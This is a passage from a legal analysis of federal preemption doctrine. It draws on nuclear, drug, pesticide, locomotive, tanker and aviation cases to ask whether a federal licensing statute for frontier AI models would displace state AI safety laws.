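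Section 274 matters most for preemption because it divides authority between the federal government and the states. Under subsection (b), the Commission can agree with a state's governor to stop regulating certain materials there. These include reactor fuel, but only in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. While the agreement lasts, the state regulates those materials to protect the public from radiation. The Commission must first find that the state's programme is adequate and compatible with its own, and it can take the authority back. Subsection (c) lists what the Commission must keep regulating even under an agreement, beginning with the construction and operation of reactors. Under subsection (l), a state can offer evidence, question witnesses and give advice when a company applies for a federal licence, but the Commission decides.

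Subsection (k) protects the power of states to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". This is a savings clause, and the original 1954 Act had another in section 271, which preserved state authority over the generation and sale of electricity. Zhang and Henderson are therefore wrong to write that the Act has no savings clause, although neither provision concerns nuclear secrets. Lawyers for nuclear companies also rely on subsection (k). They argue that Congress, in taking care to protect state regulation for other purposes, must have assumed that states could not regulate radiation hazards without an agreement.

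Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made that assumption explicit in its 1959 report. The committee did not want to leave room for "dual or concurrent jurisdiction" over radiation hazards from these materials. The materials were to be regulated either by the Commission or by the state, "but not by both".

### How the courts described the field

Judges have worked from nearly the same text since 1959 but have described the field in noticeably different ways.

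| Decision | State rule | The occupied field as the judges described it | Did the state rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Northern States Power* (1971) | Limits on a plant's radioactive releases, stricter than the AEC's | Building and running nuclear power plants, including their radioactive releases | No |
| *PG&E* (1983) | No new plants until there is a way to dispose of the waste | All nuclear safety concerns, apart from powers Congress gave the states | Yes |
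| *English* (1990) | Damages for mistreating a whistleblower | Also includes state laws that directly and substantially affect a plant's radiation safety decisions | Yes |
| *Virginia Uranium* (2019) | Ban on uranium mining | The activities listed in section 274(c), when a state regulates them to protect against radiation | Yes |

The Minnesota dispute began when the state's Pollution Control Agency set stricter limits than the AEC's on the radioactive waste that Northern States Power could release from its Monticello plant. The company went to federal court, and in *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota*, Chief Judge Devitt ruled that the AEC's authority over such releases was exclusive. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1970), he relied on the 1954 Act and the 1959 amendment together.

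The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, agreed in 1971. It found that Congress had preempted the regulation of these releases "by implication", according to ELR's *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971). The judges relied mainly on section 274, in which Congress let states control radiation hazards from certain materials, but only through an agreement, and told the Commission to keep control of reactors. They reasoned that this procedure would be largely pointless if Minnesota could regulate a reactor's radiation without an agreement. They added that Congress wanted to encourage nuclear power as well as make it safe, and that an overprotective state might stifle the industry.

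The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without writing an opinion, so it endorsed the result but not necessarily the reasoning. Congress then reversed part of the outcome in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977, which allowed states to set stricter limits on radioactive air pollution, including releases from nuclear plants. Congress can therefore give states a role in an occupied field while keeping the rest of it under exclusive federal control.

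In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a working method for disposing of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities, including Pacific Gas & Electric, sued. In *PG&E* (1983), Justice Byron White wrote for the Supreme Court that the federal government had occupied "the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", except for limited powers Congress had given the states. He reasoned that a moratorium based on safety would have fallen inside that field because it would have contradicted the NRC's judgment that companies could safely keep building plants.

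But White accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic. If no permanent disposal site existed, plants might run out of room for their waste and have to shut down, leaving customers to pay for them. States had always decided whether they needed new power plants and what kind to build, and the Act left those decisions to them. White declined to search for the legislators' true motives because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and because a state could stop nuclear construction on economic grounds anyway.

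Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the outcome but thought White had described the field too broadly. Blackmun would have limited it to how companies build and run plants to protect people from radiation. A state could then refuse to allow any nuclear plants, even if its reason was safety. Judges could easily split the same way over how broadly to define a field for frontier models.

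White's approach depended heavily on a state's reasons, which gave legislators an incentive to choose their words carefully. When Vermont tried to close its Vermont Yankee plant, one legislator proposed to "find another word for safety". In 2013 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York and Vermont, saw a consistent effort to disguise the real purpose and ruled against the state.

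By then the Supreme Court had added a test based on a state law's effect, regardless of its motive. General Electric had fired Vera English, a laboratory worker at its nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, after she complained about radioactive contamination, and she sued under state law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), Blackmun wrote for a unanimous court that federal law also displaces a state law if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiation safety by the people who build or run nuclear facilities.

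English's claim did not meet that test. Blackmun conceded that employers who had to pay for retaliating might change their safety policies to avoid complaints, but considered the effect too indirect. His reasoning supports the whistleblower provisions in the California and Illinois AI acts, which would also affect a company's safety decisions only by making retaliation more expensive.

The effect test can nevertheless defeat laws that have nothing to do with nuclear power. In one case, a glider pilot flew near a Duke Energy nuclear plant, was arrested after the company called the police, and sued the company for negligent reporting. In another, a worker accused a Minnesota plant of disability discrimination for restricting his access because it believed he had a drinking problem. Both lost because the courts thought liability would interfere with decisions about plant safety. In *Oneok* and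 *Garcia*, the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that state laws applied to everyone, but in the nuclear field such laws can still be preempted.

Much remains outside the field. States still set electricity rates, plan land use and decide whether they need another power plant. In *Virginia Uranium* (2019), the Supreme Court let Virginia ban uranium mining on private land because federal control starts only after the ore has left the ground. Most damages claims have also survived. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed a jury to award $10 million in punitive damages over a laboratory worker's contamination with plutonium, although the threat of such awards encourages companies to take more care. The Court acknowledged that this was in tension with exclusive federal regulation of safety but thought Congress had assumed state remedies would remain available. Since 1988, Congress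 has let defendants move claims over nuclear accidents to federal court, where judges apply state law unless it is inconsistent with section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act. Several appeals courts have held that federal dose limits determine whether a company was careless, so states have less control over these claims than *Silkwood* might suggest.

### New York's ban on discharges into the Hudson

The latest dispute over the field concerns Indian Point, whose last reactor shut down in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling the plant, must dispose of water containing tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that it cannot practically remove. For decades the plant's operators released such water into the Hudson River under their federal licences. The estimated radiation exposure from these releases was about one-thousandth of the 25-millirem safety limit.

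State senator Peter Harckham introduced a bill in February 2023 to ban radioactive discharges into any of New York's waters. He justified it partly as protecting drinking water and health. In May, Harckham and a colleague in the Assembly introduced a narrower pair of bills, covering only discharges into the Hudson from plants that were closing, and justified them by the harm to property values and local business. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the resulting bill that August. The law applied only "to the extent not subject to preemption by federal law", much like a clause in California's SB 53.

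Holtec sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) ruled for the company on 24 September. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, Judge Kenneth Karas combined the Supreme Court's decisions into a two-part test. A state that regulates an activity listed in section 274(c) must have a purpose other than radiation safety. Whatever its purpose, its law must also not have a direct and substantial effect on radiation safety decisions.

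Karas found that the ban regulated a listed activity, because section 274(c) covers disposal that requires an NRC licence, so he looked at the state's purpose. Holtec argued that the economic harm was really just fear of radiation, and the sponsors had talked about public panic and a river that people would think was polluted. But they had also said repeatedly that the law was about the economy. Karas contrasted them with the Vermont legislators, who had hidden their real concern. He called the question "a close call" and concluded that he could not find an improper primary purpose.

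New York lost because of the law's effect instead. Holtec could no longer use a disposal method that the NRC accepted, and would have to find another, such as evaporating the water or mixing it with clay and taking it away by truck or train. New York replied that all the alternatives were safe. Karas answered that the test concerns the company's decisions about radiation safety, so Holtec did not have to prove that the alternatives were more dangerous. He did not rule on Holtec's separate argument that the ban conflicted with federal law.

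This broad reading of *English* would displace almost any state ban on a federally permitted way of handling radioactive waste, even one with a genuine economic purpose, and subsection (k) would protect very little regulation of that kind. It is also hard to reconcile with *PG&E*, since California had stopped companies from building new plants at all. Karas's defenders could reply that California decided whether plants would exist, while New York was changing how a plant handled its radiation. That distinction is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not clearly adopted it. Only three justices joined the lead opinion in *Virginia Uranium*, and neither that opinion nor the concurrence explained how the effect test fits with the list in section 274(c). Karas kept the test because the Court had not overruled it.

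New York appealed to the Second Circuit in October 2025 (Goldberg, 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). Hochul supported the appeal and again stressed the region's "economic vitality" (WAMC, 2025, *New York challenges federal ruling allowing wastewater dumping at Indian Point*). The issue, according to Averbach (2026, *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*), is whether a state can ban a disposal that follows the terms of an NRC licence. In late June 2026, Engineering News-Record expected the judges to hear arguments soon (*Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*). They had apparently not ruled by early December.

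Massachusetts has so far had more success against the same company, Holtec, which wants to release water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. NHPR's *After six months, no decision on Pilgrim radioactive water disposal* (2026) explains that the state proceeding covered only non-radioactive material, because radioactive waste is under the NRC's jurisdiction. Federal water law makes a similar distinction. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's discharge permit for Holtec set no numerical limits on radioactive materials regulated by the NRC, but the agency treated other pollutants in the same water as its responsibility.

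Holtec lost its state appeal in September 2026 (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*). The decision was administrative, not a court ruling on preemption. Two weeks later, the company was considering a federal lawsuit (Barnes, 2026, *Pilgrim nuclear plant owner contemplates federal lawsuit over radioactive water discharge*). If Karas's reasoning is right, Holtec could argue that a ban on releasing the water affects its radiation decisions even if the state objects only to the other pollutants.

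### How much depended on the 1959 amendment

If Congress had passed the 1954 Act and Price-Anderson but never added section 274, Minnesota would have had a better case in 1971, though it might still have lost. The AEC licensed the Monticello plant and already limited its radioactive releases, which Minnesota was also trying to regulate. Under the matter-by-matter method in *Rice*, that overlap could have been enough to displace Minnesota's rules. Minnesota could have answered that the warehouse statute in *Rice* made federal authority "exclusive", while the 1954 Act contained no equivalent sentence about reactor safety.

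White gave some support to the view that the 1954 Act was enough to displace state safety laws. He wrote in *PG&E* that the Act gave the AEC exclusive power to license the possession, transfer and use of nuclear materials, and that "no role was left for the states" on those subjects. He added that section 274(k) underscored a distinction Congress had already drawn in 1954. The earlier federal monopoly also supports this view. States had no long tradition of regulating reactors, so the presumption against preemption should have been weaker than it was for grain warehouses.

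But White was writing in 1983, when he could read the 1954 Act together with the 1959 amendment. One of Congress's stated aims in 1959 was "to clarify the respective responsibilities" of the states and the Commission, which suggests that the 1954 Act had left them unclear. States could also reasonably claim some tradition of regulating radiation, since they regulated X-ray machines and radium, which the Act did not then cover. A judge could have regarded limits on a reactor's releases as ordinary public health law. Both the Eighth Circuit's main argument and the committee's statement against dual regulation come from the amendment.

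Even without section 274, a court in 1971 would probably have ruled for the company because of its licence and the federal release limits. The result would be much less certain today, because in *Garcia* the Supreme Court required preemption to have support in a statute's text and structure, and section 274 provides most of that support. Without the section, judges would also struggle to say where the field ends. For example, Karas's inquiry into New York's purpose depended on the list in subsection (c) and the exception in subsection (k).

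Among the other features, the licensing requirement and the safety standards mattered a great deal, because under them the federal agency made decisions that a state rule could contradict. Secrecy helps explain why the government began with a monopoly, but it had little effect on the power plant cases. Price-Anderson, if anything, narrowed the field by preserving damages claims.

A federal AI statute could easily include licences, safety standards and secrecy rules, but it could not recreate the years of federal monopoly, since private companies built the frontier models from the start. If Congress also left out anything like section 274, a developer arguing that the statute displaced state safety laws would have to rely on something close to the 1954 Act alone. No court has had to decide whether that would be enough.

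## Why a federal licence does not by itself displace state law

A developer fighting a state AI law would probably argue first that no state may demand more once a federal agency has examined and licensed the model. The Supreme Court has rejected versions of this argument from a drug company, a blood plasma company and a landowner who wanted to spray pesticide. Yet it has barred states from regulating locomotive equipment, although railroads do not need federal approval for each engine before running it.

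| Subject | Federal permission needed first? | State or local rule | Did the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | Yes | Damages for an inadequate warning | Yes |
| Blood plasma centres | Yes | Extra donor tests, identity cards and fees | Yes |
| Pesticides | Yes | Town permits for spraying | Yes |
| Locomotives | No | Required equipment; damages over asbestos parts | No |
| Oil tankers | Yes | Design, crew and reporting rules | No |
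| Oil tankers | Yes | Tug escorts | Yes |

### Drugs, plasma and pesticides

In April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine. A physician assistant injected Phenergan, a nausea drug, directly into her vein. The drug got into an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip almost eliminates this risk. Phenergan's label mentioned the danger of gangrene but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug directly into a vein. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million against the manufacturer, Wyeth.

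Wyeth had the kind of federal approval that proponents of AI licensing have in mind. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and since 1962 the company has had to prove that the drug is safe when used as the label describes. The FDA also approves the label's exact wording. It first approved Wyeth's injectable Phenergan in 1955 and discussed the label with the company for decades. Wyeth argued that the verdict replaced the agency's expert judgment with a jury's.

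The drug maker Wyeth lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, concluded that Congress did not intend FDA oversight to be the only protection against unsafe drugs. He based this on how Congress had treated state law. When Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962, it added a savings clause under which federal law displaces state law only where there is a "direct and positive conflict" between them. In 1976 it wrote an express preemption clause for medical devices but not for drugs. It had also never given injured patients a federal right to sue, though it knew they were suing under state law.

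Wyeth also claimed that it could not have obeyed both federal and state law. But an FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning as soon as they applied for the change, without waiting for approval. Levine's lawyers had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations that could have justified a stronger warning. The trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given "more than passing attention" to the choice between direct injection and a drip. Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the Court ruled against patients who sued the makers of generic drugs, because those companies must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it themselves.

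*Wyeth* formally concerns conflict preemption, since the company dropped its field argument before the case reached the Supreme Court. But a field argument could hardly succeed once the Court found that Congress did not want the FDA's oversight to be exclusive.

Automated Medical Laboratories, which bought blood plasma from donors at eight centres and sold it to drug manufacturers, argued that federal regulation of plasma collection left no room for local rules. Plasma centres needed a federal licence, and FDA rules covered who could donate, how staff drew the blood and when a doctor had to be present. In 1980 Hillsborough County in Florida, where the company had a centre, added its own rules. Centres had to pay a $225 licence fee and admit county inspectors. Donors needed a county identity card valid at only one centre, a hepatitis test, and a breath test for alcohol before each donation.

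In *Hillsborough County v. Automated Medical Labs* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found no preemption. When the FDA issued its plasma rules in 1973, it wrote that it did not intend "to usurp the powers of State or local authorities". Justice Thurgood Marshall thought this statement settled the question of implied intent, because it did not contradict Congress and the agency had not changed its position. He cited *Chevron*, a decision on deferring to agencies that the Court overruled in 2024, so a judge today might give such a statement less weight.

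Marshall added that the detail of the FDA's rules would not have excluded the county even if the agency had said nothing about local law. He reasoned that agencies exist to regulate in detail, so if detail alone displaced local law, almost any agency that began writing rules would take over a whole field. He also rejected the idea that a subject's importance creates a dominant federal interest, since every subject on which Congress legislates is a national concern. The company claimed that the county's rules would raise its production costs by about 15 percent and threaten the supply of plasma. The trial judge had found its estimates speculative, and Marshall noted that the FDA could issue a regulation overriding local rules if they ever endangered the supply.

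The pesticide case came from Casey, a Wisconsin town of 400 to 500 people. Federal law requires manufacturers to register their pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also approves the labels. Casey also required a town permit to spray private land from the air, with fines of up to $5,000. According to the Supreme Court, Ralph Mortier applied to spray part of his land and received a permit that forbade aerial spraying and limited where he could spray from the ground. Wisconsin's highest court ruled for him by four votes to three.

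In *Wisconsin Public Intervenor v. Mortier* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Congress had let states regulate the sale and use of pesticides but forbidden them to add to the federal labelling requirements. Justice Byron White observed that this ban would have been pointless if Congress had already occupied the whole field. He added that EPA registration of a product was not "a general approval to apply pesticides throughout the Nation" regardless of local climate or water supply, and that Congress had created no federal permit for spraying a particular piece of land. He contrasted this with aviation, where aircraft fly only with federal permission. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but called the question of whether Congress had occupied the field "certainly a close one".

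Mortier had warned that gypsy moths would thrive under thousands of contradictory town rules. White replied that Congress could stop local regulation if it caused such havoc, but had not yet done so. An AI developer who complained about differing state laws could expect much the same answer.

The labelling ban does displace some state law, however. A Missouri jury awarded John Durnell more than $1 million because Monsanto sold its weedkiller Roundup without a cancer warning. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer and had approved the label without such a warning. Seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) that the express preemption clause barred the claim. A pesticide company must use the approved label until the EPA approves or orders a change, so Monsanto could not strengthen its warning before getting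 approval, as Wyeth could have done. The same statute therefore lets a town forbid someone to spray a registered pesticide but prevents a state jury from requiring a different label.

### Locomotives

In 1915 Congress extended the Interstate Commerce Commission's authority over locomotive boilers to the entire locomotive. The Locomotive Inspection Act relies on a safety duty and inspections. As quoted in vLex's *Supreme Court Decision Alert* (2012), it allows a railroad to use a locomotive only when all its parts work properly and create no "unnecessary danger of personal injury".

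In *Napier v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law requiring automatic doors on locomotive fireboxes and a Wisconsin law requiring curtains to shield the crew's cab from the weather. The Interstate Commerce Commission had the power to require both but had required neither. Justice Louis Brandeis reasoned that Congress had given the Commission power over the design, construction and material of every part of a locomotive, and that it did not matter how much of this power the Commission had used. The states argued that they were protecting the crews' health and comfort, while the federal law aimed to prevent accidents. Brandeis answered that both governments were regulating the same equipment.

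Eighty-six years later, the Court applied *Napier* to claims for damages. George Corson developed cancer after decades of repairing locomotives and blamed asbestos in brake shoes and other engine parts. He sued the companies responsible for the parts, and his family continued the case after he died. In *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2012) held that federal law displaced the claims of defective design and failure to warn. The family pointed out that the federal act had not covered manufacturers when Corson was exposed. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that *Napier* had defined the field by the physical equipment, regardless of who made it. The vote was six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products Corp*.

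A brake manufacturer therefore defeated a failure-to-warn claim much like the one that succeeded against Wyeth, although only Wyeth had federal approval for its product and warning.

A developer could use *Napier* to argue that a broad grant of power over frontier models would by itself exclude state regulation, even before the agency made any rules. But Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority in *Kurns*, wrote separately that she doubted the Court would decide *Napier* the same way today. In 1926 the justices had inferred an occupied field from a grant of authority to an agency alone, and she thought modern cases required much more. She called *Napier* "an anachronism" and followed it because Congress had left it in place, which gives a court little reason to extend the rule from locomotives to AI.

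### Oil tankers

Washington State has twice tried to protect Puget Sound from oil spills with rules stricter than the federal ones. A 1975 law banned tankers above 125,000 deadweight tons, a measure of how much a ship can carry. It required tankers between 40,000 and 125,000 tons to have either a tug escort or safety features such as double bottoms and twin propellers.

The relevant federal statute, the Ports and Waterways Safety Act of 1972, had two parts. Title II ordered the federal government to set standards for tanker design and construction, and ships needed a federal certificate to carry oil in American waters. Title I let the Coast Guard manage traffic in particular ports but did not require it to.

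In *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978), the Supreme Court held that Washington State could not impose its own design standards on oil tankers. Justice White concluded that Congress wanted uniform national standards under Title II of the Ports and Waterways Safety Act, so the state could not turn away a federally certified ship by demanding a safer design. The state's limit on tanker size was also invalid, because the Coast Guard had already considered the problem and restricted the passage of large tankers through one of the local straits. But the state could require tug escorts, because the need for them depended on local waters and federal officials had neither made a tug rule nor decided that none was necessary. The state's tug rule would be displaced if they did either.

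White also cited a 1960 decision that upheld Detroit's smoke ordinance as applied to ships with federally inspected boilers. A federal certificate does not exempt a ship from local laws that serve other purposes, but it does prevent a state from deciding for itself that the ship's design is not safe enough.

Washington tried again after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Its new requirements included rules on crew training, English proficiency, the number of people on watch and the reporting of accidents, even those elsewhere in the world. In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a unanimous Court found these four rules preempted and sent the state's remaining rules back to the lower courts. Washington had relied on a savings clause in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Justice Anthony Kennedy held that the clause did not preserve state power over how ships operate, partly because Congress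 had placed it in a title about liability and compensation for spills.

The ruling on accident reports is probably the best precedent for a developer who wants to avoid state incident reporting. Kennedy found that Congress intended the Coast Guard's rules alone to govern a ship's duty to report the accidents they covered, so Washington State could not add to them. A developer would argue that a federal licensing agency's incident rules were also exclusive.

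The argument would be weaker for AI than for shipping. Congress has regulated ships since the 1790s, and treaties also govern them. Kennedy relied on this history when he declined to apply the presumption against preemption. The Court later applied the presumption in *Wyeth*, even though the federal government had regulated drug labels for a century, because states had also long protected people from dangerous drugs. Neither the federal government nor the states have much history of regulating frontier models.

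### What separates these cases

The need for federal permission does not explain the results, and neither does the amount of federal regulation, since detailed rules did not help the plasma company. Movement between states is a better candidate, but it does not fit every case. Congress would have good reason to stop Wisconsin from making railroads fit curtains at the state line, or to stop each port from requiring a different hull. But the Court let state juries judge drug warnings, even though drugs also cross state lines and a national manufacturer does not want a different label in each state.

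The results fit better with what Congress or the agency had written about the states. Congress had preserved state drug law in 1962 and expressly allowed states to regulate how people use pesticides, and the FDA had said it did not wish to displace local plasma rules. The Court found no comparable protection for state rules on locomotive equipment or tanker design, and the clause Washington relied on in *Locke* mainly concerned the costs of a spill. The nuclear cases also fit this pattern, because section 274 gave states a role but kept reactors under federal control.

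When no such text protected the state, the outcome depended on whether federal law had assigned the same decision to a federal agency. Washington State wanted to decide again whether a tanker's design was acceptable, which the federal government had already decided when it certified the ship. The federal government had not decided whether a large tanker needed a tug in Puget Sound.

A licence can therefore help a developer only as evidence of what the agency decided. The developer would also have to show that the state was deciding the same thing again, and that Congress had not agreed to let it do so. These cases span more than eighty years, and *Napier* might be decided differently now, so the pattern is only a guide to how judges reason.

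### An "FDA for AI"

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reports that senior Trump administration officials discussed mandatory licensing of frontier models, similar to the FDA's approval of drugs. An agency would review a developer's test results and proposed safety documents before approving a model.

If Congress copied the drug statute closely, it would include a savings clause like the one from 1962 and no express preemption clause. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would then probably survive almost intact.

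A developer could publish its safety framework and transparency reports alongside whatever the agency approved, much as Wyeth could have added a warning to its drug's label. State and federal requirements would conflict only if the agency fixed the exact text and forbade the developer to publish anything more. California's power to penalise a company for breaking its own published commitments would be even less likely to be displaced, because the state would not be questioning the agency's view of the model.

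Illinois's yearly audit resembles Hillsborough County's extra donor tests, because both add a check to a business that already has a federal licence. A developer who objected to the cost of the audit would need evidence that audits threatened a goal Congress had set, and the plasma company failed to prove anything similar. New York and Illinois could also keep their disclosure statements and the related charges, since the county charged a licence fee to centres that already had federal licences.

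State incident-reporting requirements would probably survive under the savings clause, although *Locke* makes them more vulnerable to preemption than the audit requirement. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the federal reporting rules are only a minimum.

Blocking a model after the agency has approved it is the power states would be least likely to have, and none of the three acts now gives it to them. In *Wyeth*, Stevens expressly left open whether a state could forbid the intravenous use of an approved drug, and in *Ray* the Court did not let Washington exclude certified tankers on the basis of their design. A state could make a better case for restricting how a licensed model is used, for example in its own hospitals, since *Mortier* allowed a town to restrict the use of a registered pesticide.

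This forecast depends heavily on the savings clause. If Congress copied the approval process but left out the clause, the states would have to rely on its silence. Stevens treated silence as strong evidence in *Wyeth*, but Congress had been silent for 70 years, through repeated amendments, while patients kept suing. Silence in a single new statute would be much weaker evidence. Stevens also stressed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, so state lawsuits helped to uncover hazards. That argument would be weaker for an AI agency, which might license only a few dozen models. His point that manufacturers know more about their products than the regulator does, though, applies at least as well to AI developers.

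*Wyeth* also concerned damages for one injured person, whereas the three AI acts regulate companies directly. *Hillsborough County* and *Mortier* are closer precedents in that respect because they upheld rules that local governments had written.

Even with a savings clause, the agency could later displace some of the state law that the clause had preserved. In 2006 the FDA announced that its approval of a drug label was both a floor and a ceiling. The Court gave this no weight in *Wyeth*, because the agency had not invited comment on the change and had reversed its long-held view without a proper explanation. But Justice Stephen Breyer wrote separately that the FDA might achieve the same result through a lawful regulation on specific labelling requirements. An AI agency with similar powers could issue a rule making its testing schedule, for instance, both the minimum and the maximum. Illinois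 would then have trouble defending an audit that repeated those tests.

Anyone proposing an FDA for AI also has to choose between the preemption rules for drugs and those for medical devices. For devices, a clause Congress enacted in 1976 expressly bars state safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that FDA approval of a particular device before sale creates federal requirements, and that patients cannot use state law to demand more. *Durnell* relied on that decision. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that *Durnell* strengthens *Riegel* for devices but does not directly change the *Wyeth* rule for brand-name drugs. Stanford Law School's *Thoughts on Supreme Court's Monsanto Co. v Durnell Decision* finds the wider effect on preemption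 hard to assess. If Congress followed the device model, a developer could challenge the Illinois audit as an additional safety requirement without proving that Congress had occupied the field.

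## Aviation safety as an alternative comparison

When the Supreme Court upheld the town of Casey's permit requirement for pesticide spraying in 1991, it contrasted pesticides with aircraft, which cannot fly without federal permission. In some ways aviation is a closer match for AI than nuclear power is. Private companies built the industry, and a single approved design can end up in service in every state. Congress also never wrote a clause expressly displacing state air safety laws. But judges who agree that air safety is a federal field have disagreed for decades about what belongs in it, and airlines have benefited more than aircraft manufacturers from the argument that federal law displaces state law.

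### What the FAA licenses

Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions between civil and military aircraft flying under separate rules. At one point in the 1950s, seventy-five interagency groups had some responsibility for aviation, according to the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive Corporation* (2016). The Act put one agency, now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in charge of both air traffic and safety.

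Pilots and airlines need FAA certificates to operate. The FAA issues three more certificates for a new aircraft. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate confirms that the manufacturer's copies will match that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches it and is fit to fly. For a wide-body airliner, the type certificate alone might require 300,000 drawings, 2,000 engineering reports, about 80 ground tests and 1,600 hours of test flights.

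The FAA keeps its authority over an aircraft after it enters service. A manufacturer must get approval for major design changes and must report defects. The FAA can respond to a defect with an airworthiness directive, a binding order that specifies required inspections, repairs or operating limits. Anyone who flies an aircraft in breach of a directive breaks federal law.

Congress wrote much less about the states. It told the FAA to set "minimum standards", which could imply that states may demand more, and it required airlines to carry insurance for deaths and injuries. A savings clause makes the Act's remedies "in addition to any other remedies provided by law". Congress later wrote an express preemption clause in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which covered airlines' prices, routes and services.

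Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the 1978 clause left most state aviation law alone, including laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and even pilot licensing. But a state law outside that express clause is still unenforceable if it falls within a field that courts infer the 1958 Act reserved for federal regulation. In 1989, for example, the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, held that federal law left states no room to set their own criteria for who may be a pilot.

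### Burbank's curfew

Burbank, California, banned jets from taking off from its local airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The ban affected only one regularly scheduled flight, a Pacific Southwest Airlines service that left for San Diego at 11:30 on Sunday nights. Lockheed Air Terminal, the private company that owned the airport, was among those who sued.

In *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted the curfew. Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote the majority opinion and had also written *Rice*, conceded that Congress had enacted no express preemption clause on aircraft noise and that states had long controlled noise under their police powers. He inferred that Congress had occupied the field because the federal rules were so pervasive. Under the Noise Control Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed noise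 rules, and the FAA had to hold hearings on them, decide whether to adopt them and publish its reasons. The FAA also had to weigh quieter flights against safety and the efficient use of airspace.

Douglas worried about the effects if many cities copied Burbank's curfew. The trial judge had found that flights would bunch together in the hours before each curfew, worsening congestion and increasing noise when it annoyed people most. In 1960 the FAA had rejected a similar restriction at Los Angeles because closing airports at night could disrupt air traffic across the country. Even the federal government's lawyer, who took Burbank's side, accepted that states could not manage airspace, which Douglas called "a fatal concession".

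Justice William Rehnquist replied for the dissenters that Congress had disclaimed this result. House and Senate committees had both written that the 1972 Act would not change the existing division of power over aircraft noise. Rehnquist therefore looked at the earlier statutes and found nothing in them that clearly barred a local curfew. Douglas thought the existing division already excluded the states, because the Secretary of Transportation had told the Senate in 1968 that states could not control noise by regulating flights.

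*Burbank* is probably the best Supreme Court precedent for an AI developer challenging a state law under a federal licensing statute with no preemption clause, because the majority relied on the pervasiveness of federal regulation rather than an express statement that it was exclusive. But the case was decided by one vote and concerned noise. Douglas also gave weight to a committee chairman's remark in debate that Congress did not want cities and states passing noise rules. A court that followed *Garcia* and looked for support in a statute's text would probably discount that remark. The majority also left open whether a city that owned its airport could impose a curfew as the owner. A state that buys AI models for its own agencies might similarly argue that it can set conditions as a customer.

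### How wide the field is

On 28 August 1991, an American Airlines flight from New York to San Juan hit severe turbulence that injured several passengers. The first officer had seen the weather ahead, switched on the seatbelt sign and warned the flight attendants, but nobody warned the passengers. A jury in the Virgin Islands applied local negligence law and awarded the plaintiffs more than $2 million.

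In *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), the Third Circuit held that federal law had displaced state and territorial standards across "the entire field of aviation safety", so the jury should have judged the crew by federal standards. The passengers' lawyers could point to the phrase "minimum standards", which other courts had taken to leave room for stricter state law. The Third Circuit answered that the FAA had already filled any gap above the minimum with a general rule against flying in a "careless or reckless manner".

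The passengers could still recover damages under local law if the crew had broken the federal standards. The court reasoned that Congress would not have preserved other remedies and required airlines to carry injury insurance if it had wanted to abolish compensation. It found support in *Silkwood*, the plutonium case, and in its own decisions on the Three Mile Island accident, where it had also separated the standard of care from the right to damages.

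The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted the broad view in *Montalvo v. Spirit Airlines*. The plaintiffs had sued several airlines for failing to warn them about deep vein thrombosis, a dangerous kind of blood clot, and for providing unsafe seating. The Ninth Circuit (2007) held that federal law occupied the whole field of aviation safety and therefore preempted the failure-to-warn claim.

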